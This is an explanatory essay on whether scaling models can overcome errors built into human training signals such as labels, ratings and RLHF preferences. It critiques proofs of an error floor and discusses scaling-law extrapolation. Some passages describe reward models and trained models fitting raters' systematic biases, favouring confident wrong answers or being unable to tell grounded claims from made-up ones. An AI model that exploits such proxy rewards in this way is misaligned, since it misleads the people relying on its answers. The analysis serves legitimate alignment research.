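# Can Scaling Remove Errors That Come from Human Training Signals?

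## The claim and the terms needed to test it

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to fit a body of data. People wrote the books, web pages and code that make up most of this data, and later in training they supply sample answers and choose the better of two responses. People also make mistakes, disagree and leave things unsaid, and a model can absorb all of this from the data.

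Since about 2020, developers have improved these models largely by scaling, which means adding parameters, training data or computing power ("compute") while keeping the same kind of training signal. Scaling has worked very well on average, but its effect on errors already in the human material is less clear. A much larger model might avoid those errors, or it might only reproduce them more faithfully.

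Rodriguez Dominguez (2026), in *Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck*, argues that some of these errors are permanent because more parameters, data and compute cannot recover information that human supervisors never passed on. The paper sorts the errors into annotation noise (wrong labels), preference distortion (people favouring responses for reasons other than their quality) and semantic compression (words and labels carrying less than the full content of the task). Cao (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in *The Alignment Bottleneck*. A person first condenses what they want into a judgment, then expresses that judgment as a rating or a sentence. Cao argues that because both steps have limited capacity, extra labels alone cannot push the error below a certain bound. If either is right, developers cannot fix such errors just by training a larger model.

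The *target* is what developers want training to get right, such as the true answer to a question or the response that is actually best. The *human signal* is the text, labels, demonstrations, ratings or comparisons that people supply. The *supervision channel* is the process that turns the target into the human signal, including any loss or distortion it introduces.

### How human signals enter training

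Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The model reads a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then raises the probability of the token that actually came next. The resulting model continues text, which is different from answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B after pretraining alone. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an online gambling law and the calendar for 2009. All of this resembles text on the web, which is what pretraining trains the model to produce.

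The model next trains on labelled examples. In supervised fine-tuning, people write good answers to a range of prompts, and the model trains on these with the same next-token objective. Developers use simpler labels, such as "right" or "wrong" beside an answer, in much the same way to train a model to act as a grader. Good demonstrations are expensive, though, and Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that for qualities like tone, safety or creativity, there is rarely one correct response. People often find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one.

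The third kind of signal is the pairwise comparison, in which a rater reads two responses to the same prompt and chooses one. Liu and colleagues take an example from the public dataset PRISM, in which the prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions change and that the user should check a current source. The rater chose the second response, which was correct, but we can't tell from the recorded choice whether the rater was responding to the name, the careful tone or the length.

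Developers use many such choices to train a *reward model*, a model that gives each response a numerical score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If responses A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible.

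The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding 100 points to every response's score does not change the result. Comparisons can therefore show that one response is better than another, but not that either is good. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often wrong, just better than the alternative shown.

In the last step, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards responses with higher scores. A penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from where it started. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The language model is learning from a model of raters' choices, which were already an imperfect guide to the target. Lambert calls the reward "at best a proxy objective".

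### What a scaling law measures

The evidence that scaling works comes largely from scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's loss to its size and its data. For a language model, the loss is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, the largest with about 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to the results:

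$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A, B, a and b are constants that the researchers estimate from the training runs. The term with N is the penalty for limited model size, because even a perfectly trained model of that size falls short of the ideal predictor. The term with D is the penalty for training on a limited sample of text for a limited number of steps. Both terms shrink towards zero as N and D grow.

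E, the *irreducible loss*, does not shrink with scale. It is the loss of an ideal predictor, and Hoffmann and colleagues identify it with the entropy of natural text, meaning the unpredictability that remains however well one knows the language and the world. For example, after the words "her brother's name was", even an ideal predictor has to divide its probability among many names.

The original estimate of E was 1.69. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart, refitted the law and got 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03. The Hoffmann team confirmed that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. With the corrected constants, a model the size of Chinchilla (70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens) should have a loss of about 1.97, of which the two shrinking terms make up only 0.16.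 Ten times the parameters and ten times the data, which would take roughly a hundred times the compute, would bring the loss to about 1.89. No amount of added parameters and data would bring it below 1.82, which is about as much uncertainty as a choice among six equally likely tokens.

These figures are rough. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the formula on runs with more compute than those used to fit it, and the predictions got worse as the gap widened. E is the formula's value at infinite model size and data, so estimating it requires the longest extrapolation.

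### Error against the signal and error against the target

The loss compares the model with what people wrote, not with what is true, so E is not the permanent error in the claim above.

If every writer on the web answers a question with the same falsehood, the answer is perfectly predictable. It adds nothing to E, and an ideal predictor repeats it every time at zero loss. If the text instead consists of honest reports of coin tosses, each report adds a good deal to E, although nobody has made a mistake.

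The claim concerns a model's *excess error*, which is its error on the target beyond that of the best possible model. A *floor* is excess error that would remain with unlimited parameters, data and compute. It differs from irreducible loss, which can be high for text with no floor and low for text with a high floor.

Reward models raise the same issue. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes training them as adjusting their predicted win probabilities until they match the rates at which people chose each response. Suppose 70% of raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one. The best-fitting reward model scores the wrong answer 0.85 points higher, and its average loss on this pair is 0.61. A reward model that scored the correct answer higher by the same margin would have a loss of 0.95, so training that works as intended favors the model that matches the raters.

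In practice the two kinds of error often fall together, but how reliably they do so is an open empirical question. Validation loss, the loss on text held back from training, is the main measure of progress during pretraining, while developers care about performance on tasks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably with falling loss on only 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, performance jumped suddenly, moved erratically, showed no trend, or at some point got worse as the loss fell. In one comparison, switching the held-back text from web text to computer code reversed which training corpus looked better.

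*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) found a much more consistent relationship between validation loss and task performance. Its training runs, across several model sizes and several ways of stretching limited data, all fell on a single curve. Two details limit how far this result generalizes. The accuracy curve averages five benchmarks, which can hide irregularities in any one of them. For harder tasks, the paper measured the probability the model assigned to a reference answer, not whether the model produced a correct answer.

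One result also directly favours the optimists. It comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer with a popular misconception. Without worked examples in the prompt, Chinchilla scored 43.6%, against 29.5% for Gopher, an earlier model with four times the parameters, a quarter of the training text and the same compute budget. Hoffmann and colleagues took this as a sign that better modelling of text can by itself make answers much more truthful. So a lower loss can mean fewer false answers, even on questions chosen because people get them wrong. But researchers could not have learned this from the loss alone; they needed a test with answers from outside the training text.

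### One grading job, four kinds of error

A single example can illustrate the distinction for the different sources of error. A company wants a model that can judge whether answers to questions are right. It pays people to grade 100,000 answers as right or wrong, and 10% of the grades are mistaken.

The cause of wrong labels matters more than their number. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) treats labelling as a form of measurement, as survey researchers do with questionnaire answers. It divides the error in a label into parts due to the difficulty of the item, the labeller's stable tendencies and momentary slips. In one of its illustrations, the same person marks the claim that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is as true on one occasion and false on the next. In another, a person without medical knowledge gets a claim about vitamin D and bone fractures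 wrong every time. The paper also allows for tasks on which people legitimately differ, so no single label is correct for everyone.

A simplified version of that scheme gives four different stories behind the company's 10%:

- Random slips. The graders can tell right from wrong, but one time in ten, regardless of the question, a tired or distracted grader presses the wrong button.
- A trap that everyone falls into. One answer in ten concerns something like how many months have 28 days. Every grader marks "one" as right, and the correct answer is twelve.
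- Different ideas of a good answer. Some graders pass an answer that is correct but leaves out an important condition, and others fail it. Nobody has slipped, yet 10% of the grades depart from the standard the company had in mind.
- Information the graders lack. The answers include computer code that the graders cannot run. On a fifth of the answers they can only guess, and half of the guesses miss.

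In each story, a model that always gave the verdict the company wanted would agree with only 90% of the grades. A model that matched every grade would score 100% against the human signal and 90% against the target. If the company has only grades to test with, it would prefer the second model. It also can't tell from the 10% figure which story is true, although the four kinds of error respond differently to scale.

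### Who expects what

Some theorists argue that loss in the supervision channel sets a permanent floor on error that scaling cannot remove. Rodriguez Dominguez states this formally as the "human-bounded intelligence" theorem, and Cao's capacity bound is a similar result.

Others expect larger models to overcome human error. In a 2023 interview quoted in The New Atlantis article *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over*, Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, argued that to predict text well enough, a system has to capture the reality that gave rise to it. He also rejected the claim that a system trained to imitate people can at best equal them. He said a good enough network could work out what a person of exceptional insight would do, even if no such person had ever written anything. Experiments on weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model trains on a weaker supervisor's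 labels and then outperforms that supervisor, test a version of this hope.

A third group expects new kinds of signal to provide the answer. Lambert describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program might check a mathematical answer, as the newest stage of training. Such a check is an *external signal*, meaning information about the target that does not pass through human judgment. Floor theorists do not dispute this. Rodriguez Dominguez restricts the theorem to cases where people are the only source of information about the target, and accepts that a good enough external signal removes the floor entirely.

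The disagreement is therefore over tasks for which no such check exists. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes two approaches to research tasks like these, where "human approval does not indicate correctness". Developers can train on easier tasks that people can judge and rely on the model to generalize, or they can improve the signal on the hard tasks, for example by breaking them into parts that people can judge. The first approach requires someone to predict how the model will behave on the hard tasks, where nobody can check its work directly.

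## Proofs that human supervision sets a limit

The proofs that Rodriguez Dominguez and Cao give for a permanent limit are short, and their value depends almost entirely on what they assume.

### The human-bounded intelligence theorem

Rodriguez Dominguez starts with an input $X$, such as a question with a proposed answer. The target $Y^* = f^*(X)$ is the correct verdict on that answer, where $f^*$ is an unknown function. People then produce a signal $S$, such as a grader's verdict, with probabilities $P(S \mid X, Y^*)$. These probabilities represent the supervision channel. The learner receives many pairs of $X$ and $S$ but never receives $Y^*$. The target can be any standard that the human signal only partly reveals, even if it is not an objective fact.

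Every model $f$ then has two average losses, or risks:

$$R^*(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X), Y^*)] \qquad R_H(f) = \mathbb{E}[L(f(X), S)]$$

The target risk $R^*$ compares the model's output with the target, and the human-signal risk $R_H$ compares it with what people supplied. The functions $\ell$ and $L$ measure how bad each mismatch is. Training directly lowers only $R_H$. In the grading job from the previous section, a model that is always correct has a target risk of 0 and a human-signal risk of 0.1.

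The theorem rests on three assumptions, plus some technical conditions:

- Human-only information: everything the learner finds out about the target during training comes through the human channel.
- Perfect training: as the data grow, training reaches the lowest possible human-signal risk.
- Separation: every model with the lowest human-signal risk has an excess error of at least $\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is greater than zero.

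Under these assumptions, excess error never settles below $\gamma$, however much data the learner gets. The proof is short. Perfect training brings the human-signal risk down to its minimum, and the technical conditions ensure that the trained models approach a model that attains this minimum. By the separation assumption, that limiting model has an excess error of at least $\gamma$. A continuity condition ensures that the trained models' excess error cannot settle below the limiting model's.

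### Why the separation assumption decides the matter

The proof is valid, but its conclusion follows almost immediately from two of its assumptions. Under the separation assumption, a model that has learned the human signal perfectly is still wrong about the target. Under the perfect-training assumption, training produces such a model. The proof never uses the human-only assumption, so the theorem would also hold if $S$ were the reading of a faulty thermometer.

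The human signal can lose information about the target without satisfying the separation assumption, as the grading job shows. Rodriguez Dominguez suggests instead that the assumption holds whenever the signal is not "sufficient" for the target, which roughly means whenever the signal loses information about it.

Suppose first that the errors are random, so each grade has a 10% chance of being wrong and loses some information. The correct verdict is still the most likely grade for any particular answer, so the model that fits the grades best is the correct one, $\gamma$ is zero, and the theorem does not apply. If instead every grader gets the same trick questions wrong, the best-fitting model gets them wrong too, and $\gamma$ is 0.1.

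Now suppose the two boxes on the grading form are swapped, so that every grade is reversed. No information is lost, because reversing the grades again recovers the target exactly. Yet the model that best fits these grades is wrong every time, and $\gamma$ is 1. Losing information is therefore not sufficient to create a floor, and for this kind of learner it is not necessary either.

The perfect-training assumption covers only learners that fit the human signal as it stands. In the example of the swapped boxes, a developer who noticed the misprint would flip the labels back. More generally, a learner with a good model of how people go wrong might infer the goal behind flawed behaviour. The theorem covers neither case, although the paper presents its limit as applying to any learner that depends mainly on human signals.

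In a related result, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows that if evaluators give imperfect feedback and the process that produces their errors is learnable, a robustly capable agent is guaranteed to generalize undesirably. Here too, the problem comes from errors that follow a pattern the model can learn, rather than from errors in general.

### Two variants that repeat the assumption

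Rodriguez Dominguez restates the limit using the terms of six fields and treats the agreement among them as evidence that the limit is structural. Such agreement is strong evidence only if the six arguments are independent and correct, and two of them, from operator theory and PAC-Bayes theory, make the same assumption under different names.

The operator-theoretic variant represents the target and the behaviour that people teach as two operators, $T^*$ and $T_H$, which are rules for turning one function into another. It assumes that training converges to $T_H$ and that $T_H$ differs from $T^*$, so the trained model stays some distance from the target. Proving a minimum error from that distance requires assuming that the error grows at least in proportion to it. The theorem instead assumes a Lipschitz condition, which puts an upper limit on how fast the error can grow and so can't establish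 a minimum.

PAC-Bayes results give an upper bound on a model's error on new data, based on its training error and a penalty for complexity. An upper bound cannot show that error stays high, and the proof of this variant does not use one. The proof gets its lower bound by assuming that every model with the lowest human-signal loss has a target loss above the best possible by some positive amount, which is the separation assumption again.

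### When two targets produce the same signal

The causal variant contains a better idea, because it starts from a property of the channel. If two different targets would lead people to give the same signals with the same probabilities on some inputs, no amount of such data will make it possible to tell the targets apart. The code answers in the grading job, a fifth of the total, are an example if the graders guess the same way whether or not the code works.

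Rodriguez Dominguez says the resulting error is the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability of the first target. This is hard to reconcile with the original set-up, in which each input has one fixed target and $p$ can only be 0 or 1. *NL-PAC* (Anahtarci, 2026) gives a cleaner proof that does not use $p$.

If two candidate targets, $f_1$ and $f_2$, give different verdicts on a share $D$ of the inputs, a model can agree with at most one of them on each of those inputs, so its errors against $f_1$ and $f_2$ add up to at least $D$. If both candidates would produce the same distribution of training data, the learner cannot tell from the data which one is true. Its expected error against at least one of them is therefore at least $D/2$, whatever the sample size. If the two candidates disagree on every code answer, $D$ is 0.2 and the lower bound is 0.1. No higher bound is possible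 for two candidates, because a learner that picks between them with a coin toss has an expected error of exactly $D/2$ against each.

Anahtarci also covers signals that differ slightly between the two candidates. With $m$ training examples,

$$\text{worst-case error} \ \ge\ \frac{D}{2}\,\bigl(1 - \mathrm{TV}_m\bigr)$$

The total variation distance $\mathrm{TV}_m$ measures how easily an observer could tell which candidate produced the $m$ examples. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap. If the distributions for a single example differ at all, $\mathrm{TV}_m$ approaches 1 as $m$ grows, and the lower bound disappears. For example, if graders judge code correctly 51% of the time instead of 50%, about 10,000 grades on code answers would be enough to choose between the two opposite candidates with roughly 98% reliability. The lower bound is permanent only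 if both candidates produce exactly the same distribution of signals. High average accuracy does not rule this out because, as Anahtarci notes, a supervisor can be accurate overall and still uninformative exactly where the candidates disagree.

The bound is also a worst case over the candidates that remain possible, regardless of how plausible each one is. A learner's prior knowledge of code may strongly favor one candidate, and its actual error could then be far below $D/2$.

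Anahtarci developed the result for language models that supply labels in place of people. For example, an instruction to label comments as toxic or safe might not mention sarcasm. The comment "That was a brilliant move, genius" could then get either label, depending on how one reads the instruction. In a test of Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters, both labels had a probability of at least 20% on 29 of 100 inputs. Allowing for sampling error, the worst-case floor was 8.4%. With a reworded instruction, the certified floor fell to zero, but only because the model then put nearly all its probability on one label; the instruction was no clearer. The floor was also zero for tasks with an exact rule. The 8.4% figure therefore applies only to one model and one wording, and does not measure how ambiguous the task is to people.

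*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) uses the same logic in a computer-checked proof. It proves that if a supervisor observes the same thing in two states of the world, training changes the model's parameters in the same way in both. Feedback from such a supervisor therefore cannot teach the model to answer differently when it has grounds for a claim than when it has made the claim up.

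Rodriguez Dominguez reaches a similar point through category theory, the abstract study of structures and the maps between them. Suppose people describe two cases in the same words, but one deserves a score of 1 and the other a score of 0. A predictor that sees only the description must give both the same score, so it is off by at least 0.5 on at least one of them. The argument is correct and doesn't need category theory, but it applies only when the predictor sees nothing but the description. A model that reads the cases themselves can see that they differ, though its training may not show which difference matters.

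### Where the information-theoretic variant goes wrong

The information-theoretic variant is closest to the paper's title, *Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck*. It relies on mutual information, written $I(A;B)$, which is the average number of bits by which knowing $B$ reduces uncertainty about $A$. The answer to a yes-or-no question has one bit of uncertainty when both answers are equally likely.

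The data-processing inequality states that if $C$ depends on $A$ only through $B$, then

$$I(A;C) \le I(A;B)$$

Processing a signal cannot add information about its source. Someone who has only a blurred photograph of a number plate can't learn more about the plate than the photograph contains. Rodriguez Dominguez applies this to the chain from the target $Y^*$ to the signal $S$ to the trained parameters $\Theta$, and concludes that the parameters contain no more information about the target than the signal does. The proof also uses rate-distortion theory, which gives the minimum number of bits needed to describe something within a given error. If the signal carries fewer bits about the target than an accurate description needs, this implies a permanent error.

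Random slips are a good test. Suppose half of the answers are right and each grade has a 10% chance of being wrong. A grade then carries $1 - h(0.1) = 0.53$ bits about the correct verdict, where

$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability $p$. To describe such verdicts with an error rate of $D$ takes at least $1 - h(D)$ bits. The theorem therefore implies that the model's error can never fall below 10%, the error rate of a single grade.

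A model can be more accurate than the people who grade its training data if their errors are random. If five people grade each answer independently and each is wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong only 0.9% of the time. Even with one grade per answer, a model can average out random errors in much the same way by learning from many similar answers.

The argument applies a valid result, the data-processing inequality, to the wrong chain. It leaves out two sources of information. The parameters depend on all the training signals together, and the information in those signals can grow with each new one. The model also sees the new input $X$ when it makes a prediction, and $X$ carries information about the target. Anahtarci places the limit more accurately, arguing that label noise can be learnable under suitable conditions, but that more labels from a channel do not help when the channel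 gives no indication of which reading of a task applies.

### A counterexample to the RLHF variant

The variant for RLHF compares policies, which are rules for choosing responses. A policy $\pi$ has a true value $U^*(\pi)$, and people's judgments add a bias $B(\pi)$, so training maximizes $U_H(\pi) = U^*(\pi) + B(\pi)$. Rodriguez Dominguez claims that if the bias is not the same for every policy, the policy that training selects must be worse than the best one. Two responses are enough to refute this:

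| Response | True value | Bias | Value in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bias differs between the responses, but response a has both the higher true value and the higher training value, so training still favors the better response. The same holds for policies that mix the two. A policy that picks response a with probability $p$ has a true value of $p$ and a training value of $1.5p$, and both are highest when $p$ is 1.

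Suppose the policy that training selects also has the highest true value. The proof correctly shows that the bias at this policy is then at least as large as at any other policy with the highest true value. It then mistakenly claims the reverse inequality "by symmetry". Symmetry fails because training maximizes the biased value, not the true one.

Even a bias towards the worse response may be harmless. If raters add 0.5 to b and nothing to a, response a still scores higher, by 1 to 0.5. If they add 1.5 to b, response b scores higher and the policy loses one point of true value. The bias matters only if it changes which policy scores highest, and that has to be established case by case.

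### The split into three sources of error

Rodriguez Dominguez also writes every floor as a sum of a noise part, a preference part and a semantic part. None of the proofs derives this sum. The nearest thing to a derivation is an illustration for numerical signals, which the paper itself describes as heuristic:

$$S = Y^* + \varepsilon + b(X) + \bigl(q(Y^*) - Y^*\bigr)$$

The noise $\varepsilon$ averages to zero, $b$ is a preference bias, and $q(Y^*)$ is a compressed version of the target, such as a score rounded to a whole number.

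Even this formula does not give a floor that is the sum of three parts. With squared error, the best-fitting model predicts the average signal for each input, $q(Y^*) + b(X)$, so the noise drops out. The excess error is the average of the squared sum of the bias and the compression error. If each raises a score by one point, the excess error is 4, although either alone would give 1. If one raises the score by a point and the other lowers it by a point, they cancel, and the excess error is zero.

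The three labels are still useful names for problems in human signals, but those problems do not add up to the error floor. In this example, noise contributes nothing to it.

### What the experiments measured

Rodriguez Dominguez tested the theory on real preference data, on artificial data with a known target, and on maths and programming tasks with checkable answers. Each experiment compared a score learned from human signals with a mixture of that score and another. The main measure was pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the score picks the better of two responses, which is 0.5 for random choice.

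The experiment on the real preference data used three small language models and increased the training data eightfold. In each table cell, the first number is for human signals alone and the second is for the mixture.

| Training pairs | BERT-tiny | DistilRoBERTa | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.373 / 0.411 | 0.355 / 0.395 | 0.349 / 0.384 |
| 4,000 | 0.410 / 0.409 | 0.406 / 0.409 | 0.397 / 0.409 |
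| 8,000 | 0.429 / 0.427 | 0.446 / 0.430 | 0.444 / 0.428 |
| 16,000 | 0.437 / 0.461 | 0.441 / 0.447 | 0.457 / 0.465 |

Every accuracy is below 0.5. Ties aside, reversing RoBERTa-base's choices at 2,000 pairs would give an accuracy of 65%. Results this far below chance usually indicate a fault in the set-up, such as reversed labels or ties counted as mistakes, so they are weak evidence that human supervision sets a limit.

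The results don't show an error floor either. RoBERTa-base improves at every step, and both it and BERT-tiny are still improving at 16,000 pairs. Only DistilRoBERTa gets slightly worse at the end. Rodriguez Dominguez writes that the mixture matches or exceeds human signals alone at every scale, but at 8,000 pairs human signals alone did better for all three models. The range of scale is also narrow. RoBERTa-base, the largest of the three, has about 125 million parameters, and Chinchilla has several hundred times as many.

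In a further test, randomly flipping 40% of the human labels lowered BERT-tiny's accuracy on human signals alone only from 0.399 to 0.389. Accuracy should have fallen further if the model had been learning much from the labels.

In the artificial task, two measures of distance from the known target grew steadily as the human share of the signal rose, one of them from 0.33 to 5.20. Pairwise accuracy barely changed, from 0.510 with no human component to 0.493 with only the human component. Both are close to chance, so even the supposedly good signal did not help the score pick better responses.

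The clearest result comes from GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. Each test pair contained one correct and one incorrect solution written by a 7-billion-parameter model. The human-based score picked the correct one 69.6% of the time. Accuracy rose to 98.3% when the additional score was given equal weight, and to 100% when it was used alone. But the additional score was 1 if the solution reached the true answer and 0 otherwise, so the experiment added the answer key to the score and then tested the score against the same key. The 69.6% comes from a single setting, with no larger model or dataset for comparison, so it can't show that the error persists with scale.

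On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks with automatic tests, the mixture did no better than the human-based score. Both reached an accuracy of 0.481, while the test result alone reached 1.000. The human-based score measured style, so its failure to identify working code is unsurprising. Rodriguez Dominguez attributes the mixture's lack of improvement to how the experiment rescaled the scores before mixing them, which is plausible. If the scores were rescaled within each pair, every score would become +1 or −1, and the mixture would tie whenever style and test result disagreed. Counting those ties as mistakes would give exactly the accuracy of the style score. In that case, the lack of improvement would come from the scoring method and would not be evidence for or against the theory.

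The experiments show that adding correct answers helps, at least when the scores are combined sensibly. Testing for an error floor would require measuring the error on a known target across a wide range of model and dataset sizes to see whether it levels off.

### Cao's bound on human feedback

Cao takes a different approach, without experiments, and derives a specific number. The paper dates from September 2025, and Cao had not revised it by January 2026. Nobody seems to have published a reply to it or to the human-bounded intelligence theorem. Anahtarci's work is rigorous and related to both, but it cites neither.

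Cao models feedback as a chain from values to judgment to observable feedback. Each link has a capacity, the most information it can carry in a given context. By the data-processing inequality, the feedback can carry no more information about the values than the capacity of the weaker link. Cao expects the link from values to judgment to have the lower capacity in many cases, drawing on research in economics and psychology which suggests that people simplify problems to save mental effort.

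The next step uses Fano's inequality, a standard result that converts leftover uncertainty into a minimum error rate. Suppose that the target is one of $M$ equally likely possibilities and that the feedback carries $I$ bits about it. Any method of guessing the target from the feedback then fails with probability

$$P(\text{wrong}) \ \ge\ 1 - \frac{I + 1}{\log_2 M}$$

The learner begins with $\log_2 M$ bits of uncertainty, and the feedback removes $I$ of them. The remaining uncertainty must lead to wrong guesses, except for at most one bit, which accounts for uncertainty about whether the guess is right. Cao replaces $I$ with the capacity and multiplies the result by the smallest loss that a wrong guess can cause.

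With 1,024 possible targets, the learner starts with 10 bits of uncertainty. If feedback has a capacity of 5 bits, the bound is $1 - 6/10 = 0.4$, so the learner picks the wrong target at least 40% of the time. The bound would be zero with 32 possible targets and 0.7 with about a million. This increase is the basis for the claim that more complex values need higher-capacity feedback. Cao does not estimate the capacity of real raters, and names measuring it as a priority for later work.

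Cao pairs this minimum with an upper limit on error from PAC-Bayes theory that depends on the same capacity. The upper limit is much less useful. Once the capacity estimate is substituted, it includes a term of at least $\sqrt{C/2}$, where $C$ is the capacity in nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats). For 5 bits, this term is about 1.3, which already exceeds the maximum possible loss of 1. The term also grows as feedback becomes more informative, whereas a useful guarantee would get tighter.

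### Whether the bound survives repeated feedback

The lower bound does not depend on the number of training examples, so Cao concludes that adding labels alone cannot reduce the error below it. Whether this follows depends on what the labels are about.

In a guessing game, one player thinks of a number from 1 to 1,024 and the other asks yes-or-no questions. Each answer carries at most one bit, so by Fano's inequality, a guess after one question is wrong at least 80% of the time. But ten well-chosen questions identify the number with certainty, because the answers all concern the same number and their information adds up.

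Combining noisy signals can also reduce error. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) notes that Fano's inequality, in its exact form, is tight for a channel that transmits the correct option with a fixed probability and otherwise picks one of the wrong options at random. With 1,024 options, such a channel carries 5 bits when it transmits the correct option about 60% of the time, so one signal leaves an error rate of 40%, as in the example above. After ten independent signals about the same target, the correct option has come up about six times on average, while the wrong signals are scattered over 1,023 alternatives. Choosing the most frequent option then fails only about 0.2% of the time. This is consistent with the formula, because even two signals of 5 bits each could together carry up to 10 bits, which would reduce the lower bound to zero.

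In Cao's mathematics, each of the $m$ signals has its own target, drawn independently, and the learner has to act on each target using only the context and the one signal about that target. Total information grows in proportion to $m$, but so does the number of targets to learn. The bound is correct under those conditions. It might apply to an assistant that has to work out what one user wanted from a single thumbs-down, when nothing in the conversation or in other users' feedback helps, but it does not apply to a company that collects a million ratings to learn one fixed standard.

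For a fixed standard, the bound still holds if the information is lost once, before raters produce many signals. If a rater forms a single impression that contains 5 bits about their values and then writes a hundred ratings from it, the data-processing inequality implies that the hundred ratings together contain at most those 5 bits, so the 40% minimum stands. The same is true of a million raters who all simplify the question in the same way. Cao excludes this case, the one in which more labels would not help, by assuming that the errors in different examples are independent.

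## How to tell a permanent limit from slow improvement

Nobody can train a model on unlimited data, so researchers have to infer an error floor from models of limited size. They measure error at several scales, fit a curve and extend it. But an error that will soon stop falling can look very much like one that will keep falling slowly.

### Two curves through the same points

Researchers usually fit two formulas to the errors of smaller models and check which one better predicts the errors of larger models. The first is a plain power law, $ax^{-\alpha}$, which shrinks by the same proportion with every doubling of the scale $x$ and approaches zero. The second adds a constant, giving $c + bx^{-\beta}$, which levels off at $c$, just as the scaling law for loss levels off at $E$.

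Suppose developers measure a model's error at five scales, from 1 to 16, and consider these two curves, in percent:

$$\text{with a floor: } 10 + 10x^{-0.25} \qquad\qquad \text{without a floor: } 19.9\,x^{-0.104}$$

| Scale | Error with a floor | Error without a floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 19.9% |
| 2 | 18.4% | 18.5% |
| 4 | 17.1% | 17.2% |
| 8 | 15.9% | 16.0% |
| 16 | 15.0% | 14.9% |
| 100 | 13.2% | 12.3% |
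| 1,000 | 11.8% | 9.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 10.3% | 4.7% |

The curves stay within 0.2 points of each other up to scale 16. The standard error of an error rate measured on 10,000 questions is about 0.4 points, so the developers couldn't tell which curve was right. At scale 1,000 the gap is two points, and at scale 1,000,000 one error rate is more than twice the other.

Real scaling laws have the same problem. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) constructed artificial data for which two curves were both within 1% of the best possible fit. At 300 times the range of the data, the curves differed by a factor of 74.6 in the compute needed to reach a given loss. On four published sets of training runs, curves that fitted at least as well as the one from the standard procedure differed by factors of 14 to 146.

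The constant is especially hard to estimate because the other coefficients can shift to make up for a wrong value. *Skaling* (2026) first fits the differences in loss between pairs of runs, where the constant cancels out, and then estimates the constant. For the Chinchilla formula, this method reduced the error of distant predictions from 2.46% to 0.79% on one dataset and from 5.17% to 3.67% on another. Leaving the constant out entirely is risky. When *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) left it out for six language models, the estimated exponent changed by nearly a factor of two and the fit became almost ten times worse.

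*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) recommends testing a fitted curve on scales left out of the fit and repeating runs with different random seeds. The repeats matter because scores fluctuate. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that the scores of billion-parameter models on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, ranged over 1.7 points across the last 30 saved versions of a training run. Fluctuations of that size would hide the gap at scale 100 in the example above.

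For the same reason, a formula without a constant can predict well even if there is a floor. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, modelled accuracy $Q$ as a function of training compute $C$:

$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

Under this formula, accuracy approaches 100% as compute grows. Across twelve benchmarks, its predictions for models with up to 6.7 times the compute used in the fit were off by about two points on average. In the example above, the two curves differ by only 0.9 points after the same 6.7-fold extension, so predictions with this much error can't rule out a floor of 10%.

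### Wrong answers in the test set

An apparent error floor may come from the test, because even a perfect model loses marks wherever the answer key is wrong, as in the grading job. Krajewski and colleagues therefore also propose a version of their law with a maximum accuracy below 100%. One way to set such a maximum is to add a constant $k$ to the right-hand side, which caps accuracy at $e^{-k}$, so $k = 0.051$ gives a ceiling of 95%. The fit gives the height of the ceiling but not its cause, so somebody has to check the answers to learn whether the key or the model is at fault.

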